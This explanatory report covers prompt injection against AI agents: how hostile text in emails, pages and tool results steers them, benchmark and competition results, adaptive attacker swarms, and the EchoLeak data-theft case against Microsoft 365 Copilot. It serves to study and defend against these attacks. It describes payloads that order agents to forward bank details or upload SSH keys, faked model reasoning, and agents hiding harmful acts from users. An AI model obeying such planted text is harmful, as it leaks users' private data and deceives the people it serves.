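# Which attacks on AI agents work in practice, and how to judge their severity

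## AI agents, prompt injection and four grades of evidence

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. A misled agent can send a message, delete a file or run a program with whatever permissions its owner gave it, while a misled ordinary chatbot only gives a bad answer. The best-known way to mislead an agent is prompt injection, a term from 2022 for attacks in which an attacker's text steers the model.

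How much criminals use prompt injection is a separate question. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, published the third version of its list for language-model applications, and practitioners again put prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the number of recorded incidents is relatively low. The high ranking and the low count can both be right. An attack on an agent is a chain of events, and a laboratory test usually covers only part of it, so it is easy to mistake evidence about that part for evidence about the whole attack.

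### How an agent reads and acts

An agent works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into six steps, two of them optional. The agent receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may look up documents in a database, and it may reason about a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as an address and a message body. The surrounding software runs the tool. The result, such as a web page or a batch of emails, is added to the text the model is working from, and the loop begins again.

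*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a combination of four things: the model; the harness, which is the software that assembles the model's text, handles its credentials and runs its tools; the environment in which it acts; and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. The same model can be harmless in one harness and dangerous in another, so a finding about a model cannot be assumed to hold for any product that uses it.

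Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because the developer's rules, the user's order and a stranger's web page all reach the model in one sequence of text, whereas an ordinary program receives different kinds of input separately. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers of the model process the whole sequence, with no hard barrier between instructions and data.

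In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes on the visitor's input so that the database engine can never interpret it as a command. They can't do the equivalent for a language model, because the model doesn't separate commands from data. It only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the line arrives in the same stream of text as the recruiter's instructions.

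Developers add labels to the text stream to mark who is speaking. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these labels as useful engineering but not a security boundary, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify which label enclosed a passage, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning, from the model's internal activity. They used identical training passages under every label so that the classifiers could not rely on wording. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. With correct labels, the passages of the model's own reasoning scored as reasoning at an average of 85%. The average was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the entire conversation relabelled as user text.

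The wording influenced the model more than the label did, so a web page that sounds like the user can gain some of the user's authority. The gardening test used a single open model, gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models, but the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to a commercial agent with further defences.

### Indirect injection and its relatives

Until 2023, researchers mostly assumed that the person attacking a language model was the person typing to it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks by a third party, who writes instructions into outside material that an application fetches. They named this indirect prompt injection. It involves a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for the user, and an outside source that the agent consults, part of which the attacker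 controls. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker cannot edit the system prompt or the user's request, but can write to things the agent's tools retrieve, such as emails, shared documents or comments on a software project.

Greshake and colleagues also classified the ways an attacker can deliver the payload (the planted text). The attacker can put it on a web page and promote the page in search results, email it, or trick a user into copying and pasting it. A short payload can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, which makes the visible part harder to spot.

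Several neighbouring terms need keeping apart, since people often use them interchangeably.

In direct prompt injection, an attacker sends instructions through the channel meant for the user. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules.

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the restrictions on what a model may produce, for instance to make it explain something its maker trained it to refuse. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean "jailbreaking". He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application joins trusted and untrusted text, a definition that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), instead classes a jailbreak as one type of direct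 attack, and notes that an indirect injection can use jailbreaking techniques. The distinction is useful for judging harm because the user of a jailbroken chatbot is normally the one who jailbroke it, whereas the user of an indirectly injected agent is often the victim.

Tool misuse means using an agent's legitimate tools, and the permissions it already holds, for an attacker's purpose. OWASP (2025) gives it its own category in a separate list for agents. The category covers more than attacks, because TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts and excessive privileges among the causes, along with poisoned inputs.

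Memory poisoning plants the attacker's text in notes that the agent keeps between sessions, so that the attack outlives the conversation in which it began. Greshake and colleagues gave a test assistant a simple memory and exposed it to a payload, which led it to save part of the payload there. They then reset the assistant, and it behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation, at which point it fell back under the payload's control. (The payload only made it talk like a pirate.)

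These terms describe different stages of an attack, and a single attack can involve several of them. For example, an attacker may get in through an indirect injection and do harm by misusing an email tool, and a poisoned memory may cause the attack to recur later.

### The five links of an attack

In an invented example, Ana runs a small lettings agency, and an AI assistant reads her inbox each morning and writes her a summary. She has also let it search the whole mailbox and send mail so that it can handle routine replies. A thief who wants the bank details that landlords send her writes a fake enquiry about a flat. The email includes a passage in white text on a white background, written in Ana's style, asking for the messages with bank details to be sent to an outside address. NIST describes a similar real email assistant, which an attacker's prompt could cause to forward messages to the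 attacker's inbox.

The theft fails if the payload never reaches the agent, either because the spam filter discards the enquiry or because the harness strips out invisible text before the model reads it. The attacker therefore needs what NIST calls resource control, the ability to change something the model will read. With email this is easy to get, since anybody can write to Ana.

Next, the model has to obey the hidden passage. It might instead treat the passage as part of the email and tell Ana that the message contains an odd request, which would end the attack and warn her. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, so software that detects an injected instruction has not shown that the instruction controls the response. Developers can make the model less likely to obey by training it to give less weight to commands in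 fetched text, but no known method eliminates the risk.

Even if the model obeys the attacker, the attack works only if the agent has a tool that can do the harm. If Ana had given the assistant no way to search old mail or send new mail, it would have written an odd summary but stolen nothing. David C recommends assuming the worst, which is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and another developer that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email should therefore not be able to search Ana's mailbox, because the stranger isn't allowed to.

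Tools that seem harmless can still allow exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place the attacker can read. Greshake and colleagues point out that merely opening a web address can do this, because the address itself can contain the data. Even an assistant with no tools could put a fraudulent link in Ana's summary. Removing the send button stops this particular theft, but other attacks remain possible.

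For the attack to work, every check must also fail. Ana's mail server might refuse to forward anything to an address outside the agency. Or the assistant might have to ask her first, and she might notice that she never wanted fourteen messages sent to a stranger. But she might also click yes out of habit, as people do after seeing many confirmation boxes. OWASP has a separate risk category for cases where an agent's polished explanations persuade its human operators to approve harmful actions. A fixed rule in the mail server doesn't depend on Ana's attention or the assistant's claims, which is a good reason to favour one wherever the task permits it.

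Finally, the attacker has to gain something. If the thief's email provider has closed the receiving account, the messages bounce and the thief gets nothing. If the messages arrive but the details are years out of date, the thief still earns nothing, but Ana has a leak to explain to her landlords. So a break at the fifth link stops the attacker from benefiting but doesn't always protect the victim. The gain doesn't have to be money. NIST's list of attackers' aims includes disrupting the service, corrupting its answers and stealing private information.

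An attack's success rate can be much lower than the rate at which the model obeys it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the thief sends the same email to 1,000 agencies with similar assistants, and 400 copies get past the filters. The model obeys in 20 of those cases, but only five of the 20 assistants can send mail. Two of the five ask their owners for permission, and the owners refuse. Of the three mailboxes left, one contains anything the thief can use. A researcher who tested only the model would report a success rate of 5%, while the thief's own rate is 0.1%. That may still be profitable, because sending 1,000 emails costs so little. The result for one step therefore can't be used as the result for the whole attack. These rates affect the attack's risk, which includes likelihood, but not its severity, which measures only how bad the outcome is.

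### Four grades of evidence

Published evidence about attacks on agents comes in four grades. In a simulated test, researchers attack a model that has imitation tools and data. In a staged attack, they attack a product on the market, using accounts they control. A planted payload is a hostile instruction that somebody found in public, with no proof that any agent obeyed it. Confirmed exploitation is evidence that an outside attacker made a deployed agent, or its software, act against its owner. The grades apply to the five links as follows.

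| Grade | Payload reaches agent | Model obeys | Tool can do harm | No check stops it | Attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated test | Testers assume it | Measured, often over many tries | Testers supply the tool | Usually untested | Untested |
| Staged attack | Shown, sometimes with the researchers' help | Shown for that version of the product | Shown | Shown for the researchers' settings | Untested |
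| Planted payload | Possible | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Confirmed exploitation | Shown | Shown, unless the attacker used an ordinary software flaw | Shown | Shown | Sometimes shown |

Greshake and colleagues produced evidence of the first two grades in the same paper, which helps show the difference. Their email assistant was a simulation that could read mail, consult an address book and send messages. They showed that a payload could make the assistant forward the payload to the user's contacts, like a computer worm. But the researchers had prepared everything the tools returned, and the assistant had no contact with any real system. The test established that the model would follow the injected instructions, but not that a worm could spread through an actual company's mail, which would also have depended on filters, permissions and staff.

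Simulations can also assume that attackers have more access than they would in practice. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, nine assumed access to the model's inner workings, which a stranger emailing a commercial assistant does not have. Simulations do let researchers run the same attack hundreds of times under the same conditions and report a success rate, though the meaning of that rate depends a good deal on how they measured it.

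The team staged an attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. They put instructions in a hidden comment on a page stored on their own computer, and when they opened the page, the chatbot followed the instructions. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation because Microsoft's own harness and safeguards were in place, although the researchers opened the page themselves rather than getting a victim to do it. They also tried an injection on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. It could work, but it became significantly less effective once they embedded it in a larger application, so success under easy conditions can be misleading. Zhu and Cai note that one completed run shows that an attack is feasible, but not how often it would succeed. A staged result can also be out of date by the next day if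 the vendor changes the product.

A planted payload, meaning an instruction left where an AI system might read it, shows that someone has attempted an attack outside the laboratory, but not whether the attack worked. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examines how common such instructions are on the web and what their writers seem to want. If a recruiter finds a CV with a hidden order to approve the candidate, the candidate evidently hoped that a machine would read it, but the recruiter may do all the reading herself.

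Only confirmed exploitation shows an outside attacker getting through a deployed system's defences. The fifth link may still be unknown, since an investigator may be able to prove that data left without knowing what the thief did with it. In some cases the second link is absent, because the attacker used an ordinary bug in the agent's software and didn't need to persuade the model of anything. A confirmed case proves that an attack worked at least once, but it doesn't prove that the attack works often.

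A shortage of confirmed cases may mean that attackers have easier ways to make money. It may also mean that nobody is recording the evidence. Ana's assistant sends mail every day under her name, so unless the system logs what the model read as well as what it sent, the theft looks like another routine reply. For roughly this reason, David C advises developers to consider keeping the model's full input and output, along with its tool calls.

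## How research tests measure attack success

Security researchers were criticized for testing against unrealistic attackers before AI agents existed. In the 2010s, much of the research on attacking machine learning concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that most of this work allowed the attacker only changes too small for a person to notice, although few real attackers have any reason to stay within that limit. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

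Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) made a related complaint in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. People who attack deployed systems mostly rely on simple tricks and guesswork instead of gradients. A gradient describes how each small change to the input would shift the model's output, and computing one exactly requires access to the model's inner workings.

A test can understate an attack's success rate by imposing rules that real criminals don't follow, or overstate it by giving the attacker access they wouldn't have. Both errors occur in prompt-injection research, sometimes in the same experiment, so a single published rate can be skewed in both directions.

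The point about gradients matters somewhat less here because researchers have largely accepted it. The assumptions that matter now are about the rest of the test. GCG, a well-known gradient method for language models, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token suffix. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call such methods unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the wording. Only six of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed used gradients.

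### How a benchmark is built

Most published success rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases that let researchers compare models. In a test case for indirect injection, the agent gets a legitimate task and a set of tools. The testers place the payload at an injection point, a chosen spot in the material the agent will read. A success check then determines whether the attack worked.

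Early benchmarks tested only a small part of an agent's working loop. *InjecAgent* (Zhan et al., 2024) puts the payload in the result of a single simulated tool call and checks which function the model calls next. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) lets the agent take several steps with simulated applications, such as email and banking, and then checks the state of those applications. *WASP* (Evtimov et al., 2025) runs the test in a web browser.

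*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the conditions in which coding agents work. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing errors and deploying software, and 56 attacks in five categories that range from stealing data to poisoning software packages. The agent works in an isolated environment, where it can run any command-line command, one per turn. In one case, a script that the agent needs for its task contains a comment telling it to upload the user's private SSH key, which lets the user log in to other machines.

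The software runs each task with and without a payload and scores the attacked run in two ways. Fixed checks look for traces of the attack, such as a stolen file or a changed password. A language model also reads the record of the run and judges whether the payload influenced what the agent did. An agent that only notices or quotes the payload doesn't count as compromised.

Nguyen and colleagues ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models, 26,220 of them with no defence in place. On average, attacks on undefended models succeeded 19.6% of the time according to the language-model judge and 15.4% according to the fixed checks. These averages include models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they are a poor estimate of today's risk. The rates for single models are more informative but also need careful reading. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview had the highest rate, at 41.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest, at 3.2%.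 The researchers warn against reading the 3.2% as strength, because a spending cap cut that model's runs short, and an agent that stops early has less time to follow an attacker's instructions. According to the fixed checks, the same model's rate was 11.4%.

The judge was also a weak point. In a blinded study, it agreed only moderately with human raters (a kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while a committee of three models reached 0.92. The judge tended to miss compromised runs, so the benchmark's main figure may well be too low.

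The attacks succeeded against GPT-5 26.3% of the time, yet it completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs. It often treated the planted instruction as a step the job required and carried out both the instruction and the task. Someone like Ana, the letting agent whose assistant reads her mail, could easily miss a theft if she only checked that the work was finished.

### The assumptions behind a success rate

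Two teams can test the same model and report very different attack success rates without either making a mistake. Six testing choices account for much of the difference.

| Choice | Makes the rate higher | Makes the rate lower |
|---|---|---|
| Who places the payload | Testers put it where the agent is certain to read it | The attacker has to get it past filters or into search results |
| What the attacker sees | The conversation, the tools and the exact action to aim for | Only what an outsider can see of the product |
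| Number of tries | Hundreds, with one success enough | One |
| Wording | Adaptive: the attacker revises it after each failure | Fixed, and often written to fool older models |
| Surrounding software | A bare model with imitation tools | A commercial harness with its filters switched on |
| Concealment | The harmful act is enough | The agent must also keep the act from the user |

Nguyen and colleagues tested how the surrounding software affects attack success. They took attacks that had succeeded in their simple test harness and replayed them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, with the same model and task. Of the 456 attacks, 102 (22.4%) worked again. Some of that drop is probably due to chance, since an attack that works once often fails on a rerun. Even so, a success rate measured in a simple harness can't be applied to a product. The ranking of models may not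 hold either, because the models that were easiest to attack in the simple harness did not always have the most attacks work again in the commercial agents.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) is near the permissive end of most rows in the table. It gave three small models a network engineer's task along with a poisoned ticket, alert or chat message, and had them choose a single tool. With no defence, 82.5% of the choices were unsafe. This is a fair measure of how undefended small models behave, but a poor estimate of how often an attacker could take down a telephone company's network.

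### Benchmarks that flatter cautious defences

A benchmark can also make a defence look better than it is. The simplest way for an agent to resist injected instructions is to ignore everything it reads after the user's request. On most benchmarks this doesn't hurt the agent's performance, because the request already contains everything it needs to choose its actions. Wang and colleagues compared five benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and found that none had tasks in which the agent must decide what to do based on what it finds along the way.

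Real users often set such tasks. For example, they tell an agent to follow the instructions in a project's readme file, or to cancel a booking if the forecast is bad. Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 published defences and counted 34 that can't handle this kind of work.

The AgentPI benchmark has five kinds of context-dependent task and an attack to match each. Some attacks try to make the agent call the wrong tool. Others corrupt its decision without changing which tool it calls, for instance by changing the account number it copies from a document or by making it misjudge which of several figures is lowest. Of the eight defences tested, the strictest, Progent, cut the success rate of tool-switching attacks to nearly zero, but the agent then scored below 0.3 for usefulness even without an attack. Neither Progent nor Melon, another strong defence, did much against corrupted decisions, because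 both check whether the agent may use a tool, and a bank transfer to the wrong account uses a permitted tool.

Wang and colleagues ran all these tests on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the exact scores may not hold for stronger models. But the objection to the older benchmarks doesn't depend on the scores. If no task in a benchmark requires the agent to act on what it reads, the benchmark cannot measure how much a defence impairs the agent on such tasks.

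Shayoni and colleagues guarded against this by including ten cases in which a risky change to the network was legitimate and already approved. Banning the tool that makes such changes cut unsafe actions to 5%, but it also blocked every approved change. A gate that checked for approval in a separate record, outside the ticket writer's control, allowed all the approved changes and blocked all 240 attacks. With a sample of that size, the true rate of successful attacks could still be above zero, and they put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 1.58%. The gate also depends on the approval record being sound, which the test assumed.

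### The public competition of March 2026

All of these benchmarks use payloads written in advance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports on the largest test in which people wrote payloads during the test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran it as a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3.2% of the time.

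The organisers wrote 41 scenarios, but used four in a pilot and left those out of the final results. The agent used tools such as email or a shopping service in 18 of the 41, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks in eight. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox, and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

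An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful act and its visible reply showed no sign of it. In most scenarios, software checked for the act by matching the agent's tool calls against the target, while a language model judged the reply. The agent had to do both in a single turn, so an attacker couldn't follow up on a partial success.

In return, participants got a lot of help. They saw the whole conversation up to the point where the agent would read their text. They knew the exact action they had to make the agent take, including details such as an email's identifier, which a real attacker would have to discover separately. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that some of them normally run around their models. Most of the models ran with reasoning disabled, and nobody knows whether that raised or lowered the success rates. The team later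 compared only one model, Kimi K2, with and without reasoning, and it was somewhat easier to attack without it.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its models did best. The organisers gave the models random aliases, different for each participant, which makes favouritism among the attackers unlikely. Models with higher rates had not attracted more attackers.

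A low success rate per attempt can hide how many scenarios a model is vulnerable in. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). In the same competition, they found at least one against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario.

The concealment rule lowered the measured success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful act in roughly 16% of attempts and met the other criteria in about 53% of those, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 met the other criteria in only about 24% of the cases where it acted, so its rate for the act alone must be around 2%. Which figure matters depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who wants Ana's bank details once may not care if the assistant mentions the email afterwards, but someone who plans to read her mail for months will.

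Success rates also varied by setting, from 4.8% for attacks on tool-using agents to 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. The coding scenarios came from transcripts of real coding sessions, while a language model simulated some of the tools in the others. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that this difference in realism explains part of the gap, perhaps because real transcripts look more like the material developers use in safety training. If so, tests with simulated tools tend to overstate how often attacks succeed.

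The organisers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, and no single one dominated. The most successful, in which the attacker fakes a passage of the model's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time, and most of the others worked between 3% and 4% of the time. The success of fake reasoning fits what Ye and colleagues found, which is that a model identifies who is speaking more by the style of the text than by its label.

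#### Attacks that carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks and tried each on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL and 2.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are higher than the competition's because every selected attack had already worked on at least one model.

Attacks transferred between models much better in some directions than in others. Only 44 of the attacks had come from successes against Opus 4.5, and those worked on every other model at rates between 44% and 81%. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL had a 0% success rate on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses would therefore do well to practise on the hardest one available, if they can break it.

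Few people are skilled attackers, and about 50 participants accounted for roughly 88% of the activity. But a skilled attacker's work can be reused, so the number of people who can invent an attack is a poor guide to how many could copy it. In one template, the attacker tells the model that it is inside a simulation and offers it a fake control panel. This template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only a few words changed. A single participant wrote all 63 successful versions.

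### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model against a fixed list of payloads shows only whether it has learned to resist that list, so the results can be misleading. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using attacks adapted to each defence. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

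In all their attacks, a person or program repeatedly tries a batch of payloads and uses the ones that came closest to working to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising payloads. In another, the attacking model trains on its successes. The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people looked for payloads by hand.

Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of it. Attacks using AgentDojo's ready-made payloads succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Nasr and colleagues explain the failure of sandwiching with one of the successful payloads, which presented the attacker's task as a step the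 agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against such a payload, because the attacker's task appears to be necessary for fulfilling that request.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on a subset of tasks and attacks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them. Explicit warnings in the prompt cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, more than any other defence in their main comparison. Such warnings therefore help against payloads that strangers plant widely and never revise. But the result is weak evidence of how well they would work against an attacker who keeps trying, and defences of the same general type have done very badly against such attackers.

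Models have improved since then. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) cite their company's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon and say that under 1% of attacks replayed from the Gray Swan competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In Dziemian and colleagues' replay, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro. The drop may overstate the improvement, because replayed attacks are again fixed payloads and the organisers shared attack data with the participating laboratories to help them make their models more robust.

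Outsiders will struggle to check such claims with stronger attacks. Anthropic has used Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, to evaluate its models. Kurakin and colleagues note that few teams release their adaptive attackers, because they fear misuse. The only open attacker they could reproduce succeeded in just two of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The researchers therefore built their own attacker, a swarm of 16 AI agents in eight teams. The agents test payloads, post notes for one another and study a leaderboard of the best attempts so far. Each agent gets 20 tries at a scenario, for a total of 320. The strongest attacker, a swarm running on Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in at least 90% of 100 scenarios against three Gemini Flash models and 99% against three leading open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Gemini 4 Argon was also the most resistant target, but the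 swarm still succeeded in 34% of scenarios against it.

These figures should be discounted somewhat. The swarm's goal in each scenario was to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging somebody's blood pressure while the agent was booking a chemistry tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows a stranger's instructions at all, without its ability to recognise crime affecting the result. A model that accepts an order to log blood pressure might still refuse to send a password. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model and gave the swarm a score showing how close each failed attempt came to succeeding.

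A rougher comparison left those outside defences on, used AgentDojo's scenarios and allowed about 25 tries. An attacker running on the open model GLM-5.3 broke six of 80 scenarios (7.5%) on Gemini 3.6 Flash. In the main test, the same attacking model broke about 89% of scenarios on the same target within 150 tries. The success rate can therefore change this much even when both models stay the same, though these results don't show how much of the difference comes from the defences, the goals or the number of tries.

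The attacker's quality affected the results as much as any other factor. When the attackers couldn't read the target's reasoning, no swarm running on a Gemini Flash model broke more than about 1% of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios within 150 tries, while the swarm running on Argon broke 13%. A Flash swarm that could read the reasoning broke 8%. A model that looks almost immune when tested with an older attacker may therefore look less secure when tested with a newer one.

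### What happens over many tries

An attacker needs only one success, so the chance of succeeding at least once matters more than the success rate per attempt. If each attempt works with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

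The table applies this to the lowest, overall and highest rates from the competition.

| Rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% |
| 3.2% (all models together) | 28% | 96% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | over 99.9% |

People quote sums like these to show that even a small rate is alarming. The arithmetic is correct, but tries are hardly ever independent.

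An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that every payload works once in 200 tries, or that five payloads in a thousand always work and the rest never do. In the second case, sending the same payload a hundred times leaves the chance of success at 0.5%, while sending a hundred different ones raises it to about 41%. The formula is therefore much more accurate for an attacker who tries many different payloads than for one who keeps repeating the same payload.

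Scenarios also differ in difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios. If participants had spread these evenly, each scenario would have received about 324, and at a 0.5% success rate per try, the formula predicts that roughly 30 scenarios would have been broken at least once, but only 13 were. The comparison is rough because the attempts weren't spread evenly, but it suggests that successes were concentrated in scenarios where the model was weak and that other scenarios were much harder than the average success rate implies.

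Learning, by contrast, makes attackers succeed more often than the formula predicts. The strongest swarm had broken 13% of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios after 150 tries. From that, the formula predicts 26% after 320 tries, but the swarm reached 34%. Part of that gap could be luck, since there were only 100 scenarios. More direct evidence comes from another of Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, in which attackers either kept a record of tricks that had worked on earlier scenarios or started each scenario with nothing. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, attackers broke 65% of scenarios within 150 tries without a record and 95% with one.

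Somebody who wants to rob Ana in particular can't make many attempts, because a hundred strange enquiries about the same flat would get the sender blocked, or at least noticed. Attackers who don't mind whom they rob can make many more, for example by sending one email to each of 10,000 agencies, or by planting a payload on a popular web page and waiting for agents to visit. For these attackers, *k* is the number of targets, and the useful figure is the expected number of successes, *k* times *p*. If *p* is 0.5%, the emails would succeed against about 50 agencies, before allowing for filters, missing tools and other obstacles.

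An attacker can also practise without alerting Ana, by opening an account with a commercial assistant, setting up a mailbox resembling hers and trying payloads on it until one works before emailing her. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the models they had come from, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 mostly measures how hard it is to find a good payload. Once somebody has found one, the chance that it works again under the same conditions is closer to 50%. Ana's real mailbox won't match the practice one exactly, so the payload would be less likely to work there, but no test so far shows how much less.

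### Upper bounds and their limits

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Measuring the upper bound is useful because if attackers with every advantage can't break a system, weaker attackers probably can't either, and nobody has to guess how weak real attackers are.

Nasr and colleagues give the standard computer security argument that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power. A defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails as soon as somebody finds out how it works. They don't count a defence as secure if an attacker can break it with a day on a cluster of rented processors. The competition gives a practical reason to agree. One clever participant's template worked across nine models, so a defence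 that stops the average attacker gives little protection once that attacker can copy a more skilled one.

The upper bound, however, holds only for the respects in which the test favored attackers. In other respects the competition restricted them. Participants had one turn, one injection point and one prescribed harmful act, which they had to hide. Real attackers can return the next day, plant text in two places or settle for any harmful act the agent will carry out. The published rates are also averages over every attempt, including the clumsy ones, so a skilled attacker with a polished payload can easily exceed them. Dziemian and colleagues warn against using the absolute rates as measures of a model's security in deployment.

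The bound also goes out of date, even when the target doesn't change. Testing Gemini 4 Argon only with Flash swarms that couldn't read its reasoning would have put the bound at successful attacks in about 1% of scenarios within 150 tries. Under the same conditions, the swarm running on Argon itself raised it to 13%.

A high attack success rate in a permissive test is harder to use than a low one. It shows that the model can't be the only safeguard, but not that anyone will attack or that an attack would get through a particular company's filters and permissions. As in Gilmer and colleagues' stop sign example, an attacker may have an easier option. A thief who wants landlords' bank details could phone Ana and pretend to be the bank instead of spending a week perfecting a payload for her assistant.

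## Attacks staged against commercial agents

Ana can't learn from a simulated test whether the assistant she pays for would leak her landlords' bank details. A staged attack gives her better evidence because it is run on the real product, with its permissions, filters and screens. An attack that works has got past all of them at least once.

But the researchers are still attacking mailboxes they control, so they can ask the assistant the right question at the right moment and click on their own link, which a real victim might not do. They don't have to make money from the stolen data or repeat the attack on many strangers. They also tend to publish the attempt that worked without saying how many failed. Companies that sell protection against such attacks staged the ones on Microsoft's Copilot described below, which is a reason to discount how severe they say the flaws were. Their claim that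 the flaws existed is more reliable, because Microsoft fixed them.

### EchoLeak: theft by email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. For each question, it retrieves passages that look relevant and adds them to the model's input. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email the employees who do. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) describes how his team at the company Aim Security found a way to steal data with one such email.

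The payload first had to reach the model. Microsoft had trained a classifier to catch injected instructions in incoming material, but the researchers' email looked like ordinary office correspondence and the classifier let it through. Copilot also had to retrieve the email when answering a question the sender couldn't foresee. A short email on one subject would rarely match, so the researchers sent a long one that touched on many common office subjects. Ravia reports that Copilot then retrieved it for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

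The attack also required the model to follow the email's instructions. The model did so, picking out the most sensitive information in its working text and building it into a web address. Ravia calls this a "scope violation", because text from outside the company made the model use data that only insiders may see. David C's rule would have prevented this by reducing the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it was processing.

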